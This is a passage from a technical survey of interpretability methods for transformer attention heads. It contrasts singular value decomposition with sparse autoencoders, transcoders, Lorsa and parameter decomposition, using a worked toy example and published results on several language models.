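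SVD is fast and exact for any matrix, so neither advantage makes the directions it finds meaningful. MLPs are harder to analyze this way than attention heads, because the nonlinear function between an MLP's two matrices mixes the contributions of different singular directions of the first matrix.

### Three features in a plane

The central objection to the SVD is that a model may use more features than a head has dimensions, and the SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix. Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to show the problem:

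$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Suppose a head reads each feature and writes it back along itself. On this plane, its OV matrix is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} f_i^\top f_i = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\\\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

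This matrix is 1.5 times the identity. Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as the singular vectors, and the SVD reveals none of the three features.

The problem remains when the singular values differ. If the head writes $f_1$ with strength 1.2 instead of 1, the singular values become 1.7 and 1.5, and the SVD is unique up to sign. Direction 1 now matches $f_1$, but direction 2 is $(0,1)$, which lies 30 degrees from $f_2$ at one end and 30 degrees from $f_3$ at the other. A researcher who listed the inputs at each end would see what looks like a pair of opposites, although $f_2$ and $f_3$ are no more opposed to each other than either is to $f_1$.

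Neither the SVD nor any other method could recover the three features from this matrix, because other sets of features produce the same matrix. Two perpendicular features written with strength 1.5 do, and so do five features spaced 72 degrees apart and written with strength 0.6. Weighting the SVD by data doesn't help here either. If each feature occurs alone a third of the time, the second-moment matrix of the inputs is 0.5 times the identity, so all directions in the plane are still equivalent.

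An SAE can find the three features because it uses more than averages of squares and products. The input vectors lie on three rays, and a dictionary with one entry per ray fits them well. For the input $f_2$, the inner products with the three entries are $-0.5$, $1$ and $-0.5$, and the ReLU keeps only the 1. The reconstruction is exact apart from the shrinkage, and the coefficients add up to 1. A dictionary of the two axes and their negatives would need coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87 for the same input, a total of 1.37, so the penalty favours the three true features.

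This depends on the features rarely occurring together. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both present with strength 1, their sum is $(-1, 0)$. The SAE gives each a coefficient of 0.5 and returns $(-0.5, 0)$, so it identifies the right features but its output is only half as long as the original vector.

### Many features in a few directions

In defense of the SVD, a feature could be a combination of a few singular directions rather than just one. If each feature used three of a head's 64 directions, with a positive or negative sign on each, there would be 333,312 possible combinations, so a head could respond to far more than 64 features.

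Such combinations occurred in the shopping-list experiments on GPT-2 small, where three inhibition directions together selected among many positions in a list. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found similar combinations in a toy model with two attention layers of one head each. The model had to copy the token that followed an earlier marker, and that token could be any of about 128. They split the model's weights into rank-one pieces by a different method, and the second layer's value matrix needed 11 pieces, with about five active at a time. There are 462 ways to choose five pieces from 11, more than enough to tell 128 tokens apart.

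A single direction may have no meaning of its own. If direction 12 takes part in thousands of features, its token list mixes all of them, and deleting it slightly damages each one. A researcher then needs text data to find out which combinations of directions occur. An SAE does this by searching for a large set of sparse combinations.

The reply also depends on each feature using only a few singular directions, rather than a little of every one, and the QK evidence for this has not yet been tested against rotated directions. The reply doesn't help in the plane example, because nothing singles out one pair of axes and at least two of the three features combine both axes.

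### Descriptions of signals and features

Short descriptions of singular directions should fail on new text if the directions are uninterpretable mixtures. Franco and colleagues tested this on the signals in their ACC++ graphs, most of which consist of one component writing along one QK singular direction. They traced 100 IOI prompts in each of three models, which gave between 13,406 and 22,223 signals per model. For each signal, they searched ordinary text for the pairs of tokens that activated it most and asked a language model for a short description. A language model then judged whether the description fitted contexts from a set that included both highly activating and random ones.

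| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Median precision | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | – |
| Median recall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | – |
| Judged interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% | – |

A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on the highly activating contexts than on the random ones, after a correction for the large number of tests. This criterion is lenient because, as Franco and colleagues explain, it separates signal from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is.

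High recall with low precision suggests that many descriptions are too broad. If the judge saw equal numbers of both kinds of context, Gemma's figures would mean that it accepted a typical description on about 80% of the highly activating contexts and also on about 58% of the random ones. (This is a rough calculation, because the medians for precision and recall needn't come from the same signals.)

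The accuracies for GPT-2 small and SAE features are similar but only loosely comparable. The SAE figure of 0.76 comes from another paper, which developed the labelling method for SAE features and tested it on its own set. An SAE feature is active at one token, whereas a signal depends on a pair of tokens, so it is probably harder to describe. The signals also come from a single task and had already passed a test of their effect on attention. The GPT-2 small signals outnumber the model's 9,216 QK directions, so some share a direction and aren't independent examples.

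The figures show that many singular directions are more than noise, even though nobody trained them to separate features. The decline from GPT-2 small to Gemma might mean that singular directions mix more features in larger models, but a comparison of three models that also differ in design can't establish this.

### SAEs on the names task

Makelov and colleagues evaluated SAEs on IOI in GPT-2 small, the task also used to test many of the singular directions. They used labels for the correct name, the repeated name and which of them came first to build a supervised dictionary, then compared it with SAEs trained either on IOI prompts or on ordinary web text. To test how well the features could control the model, they tried to change its representation of one of these properties by removing and adding as few features as possible.

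Both kinds of SAE contained interpretable features for the task, but neither controlled the model as well as the supervised dictionary. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts needed fewer changes than those trained on web text. This was an early evaluation, and SAE designs have improved since 2024, but Makelov and colleagues found two problems that they also reproduced in toy models.

In feature occlusion, an SAE learns one of two relevant properties and misses the other because it is slightly weaker. In over-splitting, an SAE splits a property with only two values into many features, often without a clear meaning. A singular direction can describe a two-valued property better. For example, the inhibition direction 8.10.1 describes which name came first, although the SVD alone wasn't enough to identify that direction.

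### Expanding a score over pairs of features

The two approaches can work together, because a QK matrix can act on SAE features just as it acts on residual vectors. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, so the destination and source vectors become

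$$x_i = \sum_a z_a\, d_a + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c z'_c\, d_c + b + e_j,$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out the score gives

$$x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{a,c} z_a z'_c \;\, d_a\, W_Q W_K^\top d_c^\top \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the sum is the amount that one feature of the destination token and one feature of the source token together add to the score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced attention to individual SAE features in this way.

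If the matrix with 1.5 on its diagonal in the plane example is a QK matrix, the expansion's term for two tokens is 1.5 when they contain the same feature and $-0.75$ when they contain different features. The expansion therefore shows that the head attends from each feature to the same feature, which isn't visible from the singular directions.

Its disadvantage is the number of terms. If 50 features are active at each token, there are 2,500 pairs, compared with at most 64 singular directions. The SVD can organise them, because each interaction also splits by direction:

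$$d_a\, W_Q W_K^\top d_c^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (d_a \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot d_c) .$$

A researcher can therefore describe $u_k$ by the features with the largest $d_a \cdot u_k$ instead of by a list of tokens. This should work well for QK directions in later layers, where token lists are unreliable.

Kamath and colleagues found heads that match several things at once. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku has to attend to "Sue". A query-side feature for "Mary" interacts with a key-side feature for "the token after Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles on the two sides also interact with each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak, so the table of interactions has rank at least 2, which one singular direction couldn't produce.

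They also found several heads with the same function. When Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct. The eigenvalues of the QK matrices, which can be computed without an SAE, tend to be positive in the first group and negative in the second. This fits the idea that the first group detects agreement and the second detects disagreement.

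The expansion also has limits. It explains attention scores but not attention weights, so a researcher still has to inspect the other source tokens to see why they received less attention. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, features for "correct answer" directed attention to the correct option, but error terms obscured much of how the model had computed those features.

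### Functions spread over several heads

If several heads share a function, an SVD of one head can show only that head's part of it. To measure how common this is, Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. Each feature in these transcoders reads from source tokens, moves along a weighted mixture of the attention patterns of a layer's heads, and writes at the destination token. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked less coherent.

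Functions may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They present all these results as preliminary.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced whole attention layers with Lorsa, which learns thousands of small heads that each read one direction and write one direction. Only the small heads with the largest outputs are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace a layer's 12 original heads, with 64 active at a time. Each small head resembles an OV singular direction, but the small heads needn't be orthogonal, and most are inactive at any given token. Training used 800 million tokens for each model.

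About 25% of Lorsa units draw on several of the original heads. For example, one unit predicts "you" when "you" followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. There is also evidence that one head can contribute to several units, since units with the same query and key weights often have related but distinct functions. In an automated test of how well descriptions fit, Lorsa units scored higher than SAE features in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest.

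Units in Llama-3.1-8B show how several simple functions can combine. For the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond.

Besides the sharing between heads, these results raise two difficulties for singular directions. The first is that reproducing a head's attention patterns may need many directions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from pairs of one query-side and one key-side direction, without requiring orthogonality, and couldn't match them well using far fewer active pairs than a head has dimensions. The units in He and colleagues' work have one-dimensional OV matrices but keep the full QK dimension, because reducing it hurt performance. Both findings are compatible with ACC++, which only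 has to explain one large attention weight on one prompt, while the other two methods have to reproduce all the weights on all kinds of text.

The SVD also decomposes the QK and OV matrices separately, so it does not show which QK directions go with which OV directions. Where a head attends and what it copies may belong together. Jermyn and colleagues trained features on both at once, and these were easier to interpret than SAE features that they moved through heads afterwards. In most settings, the jointly trained features also gave lower error for the same number of active features.

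### Splitting the weights without orthogonality

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies parameter decomposition to every attention and MLP matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. This method splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, chosen by their effects on the rest of the model. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training weakens each piece by a random or deliberately harmful amount, but never below its estimated importance, and requires the model's predictions to stay the same. It also penalises high importance, so that the model needs few pieces at a time.

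We can try this method on the three features in a plane, using $f_1^\top f_1$, $f_2^\top f_2$ and $f_3^\top f_3$ as the pieces. When the input is $f_1$, the output with all the pieces present is $(1.5, 0)$. Removing the third piece changes it to $(1.25, -0.43)$, which points 19 degrees away from the original output. The method can treat the third piece as unimportant for this input only if later layers ignore an error of that size, so it uses information about the rest of the model that the matrix doesn't contain.

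For attention, the method divides $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. If $r_c$ and $s_c$ are what a query piece reads and writes, and $r'_{c'}$ and $s'_{c'}$ are the same for a key piece, the score in one head is

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot r_c)\,\big(s_c^\top R_{i-j}\, s'_{c'}\big)\,(r'_{c'} \cdot x_j),$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for position. In an SVD, each query-side direction interacts with exactly one key-side direction. Here, any query piece can interact with any key piece.

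One query piece in the second layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It interacts with two key pieces, one for "it" and one for words such as "there" and "it" that often come before such verbs. If a head had only these two interactions, the SVD would merge them into one direction because they share the same query piece. The merger might lose little here, since the two interactions play mostly the same role.

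Most query and key pieces in that layer have some weight in all six of its heads. Weight alone doesn't prove that the heads share a function, but the paper includes a test of one case. A query piece and a key piece that are active on almost every token interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. The layer's heads thus partly share the function of attending to the previous token, although head 1.1 does most of it.

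The method can split a matrix into more pieces than it has dimensions, but in this layer it used only 15 pieces for the query matrix, 48 for the key matrix, 226 for the value matrix and 97 for the output matrix, each of which has 768 dimensions. Adding capacity didn't produce more pieces, whereas transcoders trained on the same model kept splitting their features into narrower ones. However, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or strongly negative, which is also a problem with singular directions.

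The decomposition is also far from exact when only the important pieces remain. Keeping those with an importance above 0.1 raises the average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.95, about the level the original model had reached after 11% of its training. A long enough search also finds ways to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces that break the predictions. Christensen and Smith had a related problem in their toy model, where the decomposed version closely reproduced the second layer's attention but not the first layer's.

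The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for larger models. The paper decomposes a model about half the size of GPT-2 small.
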